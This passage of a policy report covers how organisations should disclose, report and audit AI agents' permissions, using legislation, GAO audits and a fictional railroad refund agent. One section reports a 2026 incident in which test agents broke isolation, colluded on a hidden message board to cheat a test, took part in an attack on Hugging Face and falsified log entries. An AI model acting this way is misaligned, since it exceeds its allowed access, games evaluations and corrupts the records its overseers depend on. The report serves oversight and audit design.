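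Anthropic answered on August 24 and OpenAI a week later. Neither company gave the number of boundary violations or released its logs. In a reply to OpenAI, Casar (2026) listed the number of violations among the key questions still open, along with whether the company had told any government agency about the July incident. Casar wrote to Anthropic the same day, calling the missing number the most notable omission and adding that the company had not identified the internal systems a compromised model could reach.

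Casar is a critic of the companies, but readers can check his complaints because *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) links to both companies' answers. He set a new deadline of September 15, and neither company appears to have published a fuller reply since.

The companies had no legal duty to answer, because a letter from individual members is only a request. A committee can issue a subpoena, and Democrats will control the House committees from January. Even with a subpoena, Congress would be asking about permissions after an accident. If companies had been required to report them annually, members would have had the list of internal uses before July and a baseline for judging the agents' conduct.

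### The secrecy objections, request by request

The companies could object that the answers would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. These objections are strong against some of the requests and weak against others:

| Information requested | Harm from publishing it | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|
| What staff use the models for | Slight, if the categories are broad | Public |
| Number of boundary violations | Mostly embarrassment | Public |
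| Tools, credentials and network access | Slight for general types; serious for an exact list | Public by type; regulator in full |
| Systems through which a model could affect its successors | Would guide an intruder to the best targets | Regulator |
| Test instructions and scoring | Future models could learn the test | Auditor |
| Full logs and records of the models' reasoning | Could expose trade secrets, passwords and other companies' data | Auditor; edited extracts for the public |

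Competitors would gain little from learning that a company's agents are allowed to start training runs without approval, since they could guess this. The objection that disclosure would harm security is stronger, particularly for the list of systems that could affect future models, because an intruder who obtained that list would know exactly which systems to tamper with.

The number of boundary violations is the easiest item to publish and to misread. Suppose one developer reports 40 violations in a million agent sessions and another reports 10 in 50,000. The second reports fewer violations but has five times the rate. It may also have missed most of its violations because its monitoring is worse. Companies should therefore publish the number of sessions and describe how they looked for violations. Otherwise, a company can look more dangerous than others because it monitors its agents more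 carefully and finds more violations.

OpenAI's proposals show that some disclosure is acceptable to the industry. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. This would produce better records of what agents did, but it would not require developers to disclose what they had allowed the agents to do.

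### Confidential reports to regulators or publication

California and New York both keep the reports on internal risks confidential. The reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws, and only officials who need or have authority to see them may read them. Confidentiality lets a company write frankly about a weakness it has not yet fixed. It also lets a regulator ask for details that no company would publish, such as which agents hold powerful credentials.

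The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job. The Next Web makes this complaint about the EU's AI Office, which publishes nothing about whether it has used its new powers. California's approach also relies on government competence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks it. If the officials reading the quarterly summaries lack the skill or time to question them, the government's check fails and the public has no way to know.

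Legislators might not see the summaries either. New York's law expressly allows the office to pass them to other government bodies. California's equivalent provision mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not the internal risk summaries. Both states will also produce annual reports, California's from 2027 and New York's from 2028. These will contain anonymous, combined information about incidents, and need not show what any company's agents are allowed to do.

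A better arrangement would require each large developer to give the regulator a full list of internal permissions that could affect outsiders, future models or the company's own safeguards, and to publish a one-page version. That page might state, for example, that agents may start experiments costing up to a fixed amount, may not change their own monitoring, and need approval to contact outside systems. It might also name the executive responsible. The regulator would publish the date it received the full list and the number of permissions of each type. Outsiders could then see when a company had filed nothing, or when its number of permissions had tripled.

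SB 53 already has a suitable rule for redacting the public version. A developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. A developer could hide the exact spending limit, but readers would know that a limit existed.

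California may soon have a chance to add such a duty. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on November 18 the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including continuing oversight of developers.

Britain could do the same internationally. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes the G20 countries will agree to during its presidency in 2027. Under 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, developers would be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. These commitments don't mention permissions, but the compact's first principle is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and an outside expert could hardly check that without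 knowing what the AI was allowed to do. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could include a list of internal permissions.

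## Reporting changes, emergencies and incidents

An annual list of standing permissions can become outdated soon after an organization compiles it. If, a week later, the railroad raised its refund agent's daily cap from $25,000 to $100,000, readers would rely on the old figure for almost a year. The US inventory of AI uses has this weakness because OMB requires it only once a year.

### How authority grows without a new grant

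An official who raises a cap at least knows about the change, but an agent's effective authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should.

Suppose the railroad saves time by letting its luggage agent use the refund agent's login. Claims for lost bags are larger than claims for late trains, so a technician raises the login's limit from $200 to $1,500 per claim. The refund agent can now also pay up to $1,500 per claim, although nobody has changed its entry in the register.

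A stronger model can have the same effect. The refund agent's login has always allowed changes to passengers' bank details, but its old model could only fill in a payment form. The new model can write and run programs, so it can find and use this access.

Organizations that want to adopt new models quickly have a reason to reuse the approvals they gave earlier ones. A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon aim to put new AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, partly by reusing documents from earlier authorizations. Those documents mainly concern security, not what an agent may do without asking, but officials in a hurry could carry over the agent's permissions too. The draft also calls for a registry of each system's version history, which could show when a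 new model began operating under an old permission.

### Which changes to report

If organizations reported every change, readers would miss the important ones. A workable rule is to report a change if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Can the agent now take an action without approval that it could not take before, or affect people or systems it could not reach before?
2. Has the most damage it could do before someone stopped it risen by more than a quarter since the last report?
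3. Has anyone removed or weakened a check, such as a human approval, a reviewing model, a log or an off switch?
4. Does a new model, tested on the same cases under the same permission, take actions the old one did not?

These questions are about what the agent can do, so an official cannot avoid reporting a change by leaving the written permission unchanged. The railroad would have to report the shared login, for example, because the refund agent can now pay a $1,500 claim that used to go to a person.

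The one-quarter threshold is arbitrary, and a legislature might choose a lower one for weapons, but a fixed number is harder to dispute than a word like "material". Each new figure must be compared with the last one reported. Otherwise the railroad could raise its $25,000 cap by 9% ten times, to about $59,000, without reporting anything.

Vendors update models often, but answering the question about new models need not take much work, because an organization can run a fixed set of test cases automatically. A model that passes may still be unsafe, so the register should record every change of model, even one that needs no report. Investigators could then find out which model was running on a given day.

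Changes that only narrow a permission can also go into the register without a separate notice. If the responsible official decides not to report a borderline case, they should record why, so that an auditor can challenge the decision.

An organization can't report an accidental change until someone notices it, so software should compare the agents' actual settings and credentials with the register every night. When it finds a difference, the organization should report the change and the date it began. For the refund agent, correcting the public entry within a week would be enough. Legislators need individual notices only about permissions that could cause grave harm.

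### Permissions granted in an emergency

Suppose attackers are spreading through the defense department's network at 2 a.m., and the duty officer raises the limit on how many servers the cyber-defense agent can disconnect from 20 an hour to 200. The officer cannot wait for a committee. But the agent could now disconnect all 2,000 of the department's servers in ten hours, and if everyone forgets to restore the old limit, the new one could last for years.

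The committee would need prompt notice of the change, and the 30 days allowed for reporting a weapon's waiver would be too long because the attack would probably be over by then. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has a better deadline. It would normally require the secretary of defense to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a category of "high-consequence" AI, such as autonomous weapons or AI that recommends targets. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment and give the reasons. The notice would describe the mission and safeguards and identify the people accountable.

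The emergency exception in Gillibrand's bill only delays the notice and does not require the emergency deployment to end. The bill also requires notice only for the initial deployment of each category, so the department could later widen a permission without sending another notice.

Automatic expiry prevents an emergency permission from staying in force because someone forgot to cancel it. It works best if the credential itself stops working at the deadline. The agent should then return to its ordinary limit instead of shutting down, since the attack may still be going on. But people outside the department would not learn of the permission through its expiry, and an officer could issue a new one each morning.

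Requiring a named official to renew a permission makes somebody responsible for continuing it, but renewal can become a formality. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades. Signing the notice is easy for a president, and Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

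The three methods work better together. For example, the higher server limit could expire after 72 hours, and the department could have to notify the committee within 48 hours. Only someone senior to the duty officer could renew the limit, and no more than twice. After nine days, the department would have to use its normal approval process. The numbers could differ, but the department should notify the committee before the first renewal, while the committee can still object to it.

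### Emergency powers prepared in advance

US officials have prepared presidential emergency action documents since the Eisenhower administration. These are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president could sign immediately in a crisis such as a nuclear attack. Government records about early versions describe plans to detain people considered dangerous, suspend their right to challenge detention in court, and censor the news. Justice Department budget papers from the late 2010s referred to 56 documents. The documents are secret, and none is known to have been released or leaked.

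Unlike Eisenhower's instructions to his generals, these drafts give nobody authority until a president signs them, so they are not yet standing permissions. But they largely determine the terms of the permission, because a president with only minutes to decide is unlikely to rewrite them.

In 2020 Senator Ed Markey proposed requiring presidents to give the documents to congressional committees. The House passed a similar requirement in December 2021 as part of the Protecting Our Democracy Act, but the Senate did not pass it. Committees would have received each document after it was approved or revised, even if no president had used it.

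A president could object that the drafts contain confidential legal advice or plans an enemy could exploit. The risk of exploitation justifies withholding details such as where officials would shelter, but it is a weaker reason to hide a legal claim, such as that the president may detain citizens without trial. Congress's lawyers could examine that claim calmly before a crisis but might not have time during one.

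An agency can prepare emergency powers for an AI agent in the same way. The defense department might build an "attack mode" for its cyber-defense agent and leave it switched off. This mode might have the limit of 200 servers but no list of exempt machines. The register should include the mode as soon as it exists and name the people who may switch it on. If the department reported the mode only when it was used, the committee would first hear of it during or after an attack.

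### Comparing what an agent did with what it was allowed to do

A permission report describes what an agent was allowed to do, while an incident report describes what happened. Legislators need both to know what went wrong:

| | Within the permission | Outside the permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Refund agent pays 300 forged claims of under $200 each | Refund agent pays a forged $900 claim in five parts |
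| **No harm** | Refund agent pays a valid claim | Refund agent tries an administrator's login, but the system refuses it |

The railroad loses money in both harmful cases, but they need different remedies. The 300 small claims show that the permission was too loose, so the railroad should require better proof from passengers. The $900 claim shows that the payment system did not enforce the limit. A reader would need the incident reports to learn of either case, and might also need the permission reports to tell them apart.

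The failed login is a near miss, and it deserves a report because another system might have accepted it. Every incident report should identify the relevant entry in the permission register, including the version in force on the day of the incident.

### Incident reporting in the defense bills

The House's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft defines incidents to include near misses, serious losses of performance, and any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". Like the Stop Rogue AI Act's standards, the program would work much better if a permission register recorded those guardrails.

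Staff and contractors would report incidents promptly to a designated official, who would decide whether each needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. The draft would protect people who report in good faith from retaliation, which is important because the person who notices a mistake may have made it.

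Congress would learn much less than the official would. The defense committees would receive an annual report from 2027 through 2031 covering the number of reports, the main trends and any corrective action. It would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and would not have to describe any particular incident. The draft also gives "promptly" no fixed meaning.

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's version would establish a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The version also incorporates much of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which would make the department keep target data, the system's decision logic and a record of the operators' actions for review after an attack. The record of the operators' actions is especially useful because it can show whether a person chose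 the target or only watched the machine choose it.

The same Senate bill directs the Pentagon to set up a department-wide system for deploying and using agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. More agents would mean more permissions and incidents to report.

Gillibrand's separate bill would inform Congress fastest. AI contractors would have 72 hours to report events such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying behavior, including "unauthorized autonomous action". The secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The committees would hear about a contractor's misbehaving agent within about two weeks of its discovery, instead of in an annual total.

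None of these programs is law. Congress has not finished the defense bill, and on July 23 senators withdrew the motion to begin debating their version, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The Pentagon has continued without the bill. On December 3 it published a memo on establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

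### A voluntary database of flaws

Two Democrats and a Republican introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), in the House on June 18. It would cover AI generally, not only the Pentagon's. NIST, the federal standards agency, would run a program for companies, researchers and others to report flaws voluntarily, and a national database would collect them.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), a proposed replacement text, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow an AI system to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require harm or intent to harm. If a refund agent could evade its limit by splitting payments, that would probably count as a flaw even if the agent had never done it. If the flaw were reported, other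 organizations using the same product could check their own payment systems.

The bill is more cautious about incidents. NIST would only bring people together to consider a voluntary process for tracking them, and to assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost. Congress would receive a report within three years of enactment. Because reporting would be voluntary, a company could keep quiet about an embarrassing flaw, so the database would be better for sharing warnings than for holding organizations to account.

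H.R. 9333 will expire in January unless Congress passes it. A similar 2024 bill, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, is already defunct, according to its AGORA entry.

### Publishing secret permissions later

Most of the nuclear instructions stayed secret for four decades or more. Some permissions have to be secret when officials grant them, but few need to stay secret that long. Each secret entry in a register should therefore have a date for reviewing the secrecy and a date for publication.

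If an entry about an AI agent's permission is kept secret, the department might review that decision every two years and publish the entry five years after the permission ends. To delay publication, an official other than the one who granted the permission would have to give a written reason and set a new date. The department would publish the number of delayed entries each year so that outsiders could see whether delay had become routine.

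US rules have long declassified historically valuable records automatically after 25 years by default, with many exceptions. That is too long to wait for most agents' permissions, because the software would be obsolete and the officials who approved the permission would probably have retired. But five years may be too short for some details, such as how a weapon recognizes a target. In that case, the department could publish the permission's existence and limits on schedule and withhold only the recognition method.

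Delayed publication works only if the department keeps the evidence until the review is complete. It should keep every version of the permission, the approvals, the settings and credentials, the name of the model, and the notices it sent to legislators. It should also keep logs of the agent's actions, which an auditor will need. If storing all the logs is too expensive, it could keep those connected to incidents and a random sample of the rest.

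### The National Archives' guidance on AI records

US agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. On August 21, 2026, the Archives sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The government's acting chief records officer wrote in the cover memo that the guidance addresses only records management, not AI governance or security (Fischer, 2026).

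Under the guidance, whether using AI creates a federal record depends on what the agency does with the material, for instance whether staff rely on it for a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system. Query results that nobody uses are probably not a record, but a meeting summary that staff circulate probably is.

The guidance lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text. In all five, AI produces text for a person, so agencies have to work out for themselves how the rules apply to agents. If a federal agency ran the refund agent, the likely results would be:

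| Material | Is it a federal record? |
|---|---|
| Memo granting the permission | Probably |
| Agent's instructions, saved in an agency system and used for its work | Probably |
| Record of each payment | Yes, because agencies must document essential transactions |
| Log of the agent's steps, held only by the vendor | Possibly not |
| The same log, after the agency captures it for an investigation | Yes |
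| Unmodified commercial model | No |

The main problem is preserving the agent's log. The National Archives calls logs of queries and results "audit trails" and advises that keeping one inside an AI system does not by itself make it a record. It becomes a record if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. That is reasonable for an employee's abandoned research, but when an agent pays someone, the payment record may show only the amount and the recipient, while the log shows that the agent accepted a blurred photo as proof. If the vendor deletes the log after 90 days and someone discovers the fraud after 120, the agency will have no log to capture.

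Agencies may also destroy a "transitory" record, one they need for less than 180 days, as soon as they no longer need it. This exception does not cover records needed for financial or legal obligations, so it should not apply to evidence for a refund. The memo granting the permission is better protected. The government's general disposal schedules do not cover AI policy documents, so an agency would normally need approval for its own schedule before destroying one.

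The Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. It could help by stating that a log becomes a record when an agent acts on the agency's behalf, even if no one is investigating. In Australia, the records managers' professional body RIMPA (2025) describes a more risk-based approach, in which agencies may have to keep the prompts and inputs behind higher-risk outputs.

Permissions that a president signs come under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to save their official records. Former heads of the National Archives have asked a federal appeals court to reject the Trump administration's effort to ignore that law, according to American Oversight's *Former US archivists warn that Trump's effort to ignore records law jeopardizes national security* (2026). If the administration wins, a president might be able to destroy a secret permission before its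 publication date.

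## Auditing whether the disclosure is complete and true

A published list of standing permissions can omit some or describe them wrongly, and readers usually cannot tell. The railroad's passengers, for example, cannot see whether the payment system stops the refund agent at $25,000 a day. An auditor can check by comparing the published list with the internal register, the register with the credentials that work today, and the credentials with the logs of what the agents did.

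### Three comparisons

Suppose the railroad publishes 180 permissions and has 200 in its internal register. The auditor matches the two lists. Of the 20 permissions missing from the public list, 15 have a recorded reason for secrecy and a review date. The other five have neither, so the railroad either forgot to publish them or withheld them improperly. The auditor also compares the details of each published entry with the register, and might find that a public entry still gives a daily cap of $25,000 although the railroad raised it to $40,000 in March.

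A permission could be missing from both lists, so the auditor next checks the systems that accept the agents' logins, such as the payment system and the cloud accounts, and notes what each login allows. Suppose the auditor finds 212 live permissions, of which 195 match the register and 17 are missing from it. Five register entries have no working login, perhaps because the railroad canceled the access without updating the entry. The comparison also exposes understated authority, such as a login that can pay $5,000 when its written limit is $200. The auditor should copy the settings without warning, because a railroad given a month's notice could temporarily narrow its logins.

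Many organizations may do badly at this stage. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) found that six of the nine bodies did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An agency that does not know what access its employees have is unlikely to have a better record of its AI agents' access.

Credentials show what an agent could do, so the auditor finally reads the logs to see what it did. The logs might show five payments that together settled one $900 claim, luggage claims paid with the refund agent's login, or an agent using access that nobody had issued to it. Logs can have gaps, so the auditor also needs a record outside the railroad's control. If the bank made 12,400 payments in a month and the agents' log has only 12,310, the railroad has to explain the other 90.

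Each comparison requires more access than the one before. Matching the lists takes two documents, while reading the logs may expose passengers' bank details. If the railroad refuses access at some point, the auditor can still publish the earlier results and report the refusal.

### How many permissions to check

An agency may have too many live permissions to check them all, so the auditor draws a random sample. If 5% of the permissions are unlisted, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance that all 59 are listed is 0.95^59, or about 5%.

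For any unlisted share *p*, the sample needed is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up:

| Share of live permissions unlisted | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the share gives nearly the same answer. A small agency needs fewer checks. If it has 200 live permissions and ten are unlisted, a sample of 51 is enough.

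An auditor who checks 59 permissions and finds them all listed has good evidence that fewer than about 5% of the agency's permissions are unlisted. In an agency with 2,000 live permissions, almost 100 could still be unlisted. If three of the 59 are unlisted, the best estimate for the whole agency is about 100, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 280.

A random sample is also as likely to include a permission to book meeting rooms as one to stop pension payments. The auditor should therefore check every permission that could cause serious harm and sample only the rest.

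Sampling cannot reveal omissions if the agency chooses the list from which the auditor samples. Suppose an agency has 1,000 live permissions, leaves 50 out of its register, and gives the auditor the other 950 to sample. Every permission the auditor draws will be in the register, so even checking all 950 would not reveal an omission. A list of credentials has the same weakness if the agency prepares it and leaves out one cloud account. Auditors therefore have to build their own list from the live systems and check it with outsiders, such as banks and AI vendors, who know which accounts the agency has.

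### GAO's review of 23 agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, carried out an early, large-scale check of US agencies' inventories of their AI uses. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 major civilian agencies. GAO compared their inventories for fiscal year 2022 with what federal guidance required. It also ran electronic tests for missing data, duplicates and obvious errors, and reviewed written answers from officials.

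Twenty agencies reported 1,241 current and planned uses of AI. Only five gave complete information for every use. Thirteen left out required details, and for 346 uses GAO could not tell from the inventory whether the system was planned or already running. When asked for the status of one use, the Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved", which was not one of the choices.

Some agencies listed items they should have left out. Nine included a total of 277 research projects that the rules excluded, four had duplicates, and the State Department later removed 15 uses because they were not AI. Officials blamed staff mistakes and different readings of the instructions, among other things. These errors look more like carelessness than concealment, but they would still make it hard for a legislator to rely on the totals.

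GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of federal AI requirements. None of the four was among the 15 recommendations to correct an inventory. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Veterans Affairs had submitted newer inventories, but GAO found gaps in both. Agencies have since filed inventories under different rules, so the 2023 findings are a baseline rather than a measure of current errors. The agencies' limited response shows that an auditor's recommendations may change little unless Congress follows up.

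Another limit of the review matters more for permissions. The auditors mostly tested the lists agencies had submitted, so they could find a blank field much more easily than a missing system. The Small Business Administration was one of three agencies that reported no AI uses. According to ExecutiveGov, Senator Joni Ernst asked in 2024 why it had not listed certain uses, although it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programs and to screen pandemic relief. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026. Its officials told auditors they could not determine why it had published none earlier, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on small-business programs.

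### Tools missing from the tax agency's list

GAO searched more thoroughly for omissions at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For its March 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, auditors compared the agency's public and internal inventories of AI uses, then searched documents and interviewed officials to find uses missing from both.

In December 2024 the public inventory listed 49 IRS AI uses and the internal one listed 107. Agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research, so the gap of 58 does not prove that the IRS broke the rules. An auditor would have to check why each use was left out. By June 2025 the internal inventory had grown to 126 uses, and the IRS had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as research it did not have to report.

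Some uses were not in the internal inventory either. The IRS had left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and the responsible officials said they had not known the service used AI. The criminal investigation unit had also left out several contracted tools that gather online information to build cases. Its officials said the government's 2024 instructions had been unclear, and that they might also have omitted the tools to avoid revealing information outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses. GAO suggested describing such tools in general terms and keeping the details in a separate, restricted inventory.

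Other uses were added to the inventory late. The IRS, for example, began work in November 2022 on a system to identify employees who might be insider threats, but did not list it until June 2025. An auditor who checked that month only whether the system was listed would have missed the delay of two and a half years. Audits of permissions should therefore compare the date an agent got its access with the date its entry appeared.

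The auditors also found flaws in 62 entries. One covered AI that the IRS had developed to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units were now using it to select taxpayers for audits based on risk. IRS officials counted all of this as one use because the goal was similar. GAO thought separate entries would be more accurate, since the units' programs affect different taxpayers. The same dispute would arise over permissions if an agency gave an agent new powers under an existing entry.

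Staff cuts led the IRS to suspend its quality reviews of entries in early 2025, which made the problems harder to fix. By May, it was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

### The Dutch government's 433 systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit has compared public and private lists of AI systems across the Dutch central government. It asked 70 organizations for an inventory of their AI systems and interviewed 11 of them in depth (Netherlands Court of Audit, presentation, 2024). The organizations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Focus on AI in central government*, 2024).

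Some of the 95% of systems missing from the register were properly left out. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that agencies do not have to register every system, and 167 of the 433 were still experimental. But the organizations supplied the inventories themselves, so the audit could not count systems they had forgotten or concealed.

The auditors also concluded that organizations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. A permission register would create the same incentive if agencies had to report only serious permissions to the legislature. An official could avoid reporting a permission by calling it minor, so auditors should include in their sample some permissions that the agency has classified as minor.

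Local governments, which use most public-sector AI in the Netherlands, receive less scrutiny. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) describes municipal councils that doubt their own knowledge of AI and notes that only a few local audit bodies study it, and only sporadically. A city like the one with the parking agent would probably need help from a national auditor.

### The OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated

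The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to OpenAI's offices for six days.

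The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. This access let them establish that agents had organized large joint projects to cheat on the test. The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The transcripts also show agents joining the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

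The agents' written instructions were clear enough but did not restrain them. A register that recorded only "agents work in isolation on the assigned task" would have misstated what they could do in practice, and only the logs would have shown how far they went. An entry should therefore state which limits a system enforces and which exist only as instructions.

METR's work also shows why it matters who chooses the sample. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a broader search for agents that had used the board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the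 board. This was a good test because it checked one record against another, although OpenAI had supplied both.

In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified entries to show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no sign of successful large-scale tampering but could not rule it out. Auditors therefore need a copy of the log stored where the agents cannot reach it.

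Much of what a legislator would want to know was outside the investigation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, or whether the planned remedies would work. The investigators also did not examine the use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which OpenAI says began in May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. None of the seven questions asked for a full list of the access OpenAI had given the agents.

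The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Because there was far more text than three people could read in six days, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and accepted other agents' descriptions of their conduct too readily, and was not confident that the model would have noticed deliberate deception. A future investigation should at least have another developer's model repeat part of the analysis.

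OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It acknowledged that it had made some wording and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A reader commenting on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and a law requiring such access after serious incidents if companies would not agree to it.

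METR has called for broader investigations to examine whether particular training caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These investigations could take weeks or months.

The timeline shows why an outsider should check the remedies. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July after agents gained unauthorized access to an internal system. It made changes and approved a restart on July 7. By the next day, agents were again communicating without permission. If a company had to show an independent auditor that the isolation worked before it could restart, it would lose a few days but might avoid a second incident.

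### Who should do the audit

No existing type of auditor is strong on everything the work requires:

| Auditor | Independence | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative audit office | High, because it works for the legislature | Cleared staff, but weaker access to intelligence records | Some specialists | Legal right to most agency records |
| Inspector general | Lower, because the office is inside the agency and the president can remove its head | Usually good | Varies by agency | Agency records; subpoenas for companies' documents |
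| Regulator | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure | Often limited | Varies | Whatever the law grants, often including documents |
| Private evaluator | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Usually none | Often the highest | None beyond its contract |

A legislative audit office is the best choice to lead audits of government agencies. GAO can work with classified material. To choose cases for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), it reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at the Defense Department. But it deliberately selected 13 varied purchases from four agencies, so the results do not show how common a problem is. A permission audit would need random samples as well.

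GAO can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, except foreign intelligence records, but it cannot easily make officials explain the records it gets. During GAO's 2025 review of AI requirements, the Office of Management and Budget and the White House science office declined to meet the auditors, though the science office sent written comments. Inspectors general could fill some of the gaps, since they already work inside the agencies and can return at short notice. But they are a poor substitute for GAO if the president, who can fire them, is hiding the permission.

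Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the Defense Department must also assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, and brief the defense committees within 30 days of finishing. This is not an audit as this report uses the term, because the department's chief AI officer leads the team that writes the standards. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. An agent that controls a whole network could fall below that threshold if only three technicians supervise it.

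Private evaluators can supply skills that public auditors lack, but the audited body should not hire them or set their questions. The audit office or regulator could choose the evaluator, define the scope and require the company to provide access. It could pay the evaluator from a fee on all large developers, so that no evaluator would depend on pleasing one company. The regulator should decide what to redact, after hearing the company's objections.

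### Whistleblowers

Random samples are bad at finding a single hidden permission. If an agency with 2,000 live permissions has concealed one, a sample of 59 has only about a 3% chance of including it. But the technician who set up the login for that permission knows it exists. Employees are therefore an especially valuable check on omissions, including permissions on systems the auditor has never heard of.

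An employee can report an omission from the register only if they know what is in it. Agencies should let staff see the entries for the agents they work with, even if the public version leaves out the details. The railroad's technician could then notice that the luggage agent's access to the payment system was missing from the entry. In secret programs, everyone with clearance for the program could see the entry.

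Employees also need a safe way to report missing or false disclosures. If the permission is classified, they should be able to report to an inspector general or to a legislative committee whose staff are authorized to hear the details, and the law should protect them from losing their job or clearance. For companies, California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer in another department who found an unlisted login would probably not qualify. A disclosure law should protect anyone who reports in good faith that a permission was left out or falsely described, even if no harm has occurred.

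Some employees' reports of undisclosed permissions will be mistaken, and others may come from employees with a grudge. An auditor can test a report without relying on the employee's word by looking up the agent's login, comparing its permissions with the register and reading the log. The auditor should also check similar systems run by the same office, since an official who left out one permission may have left out others.
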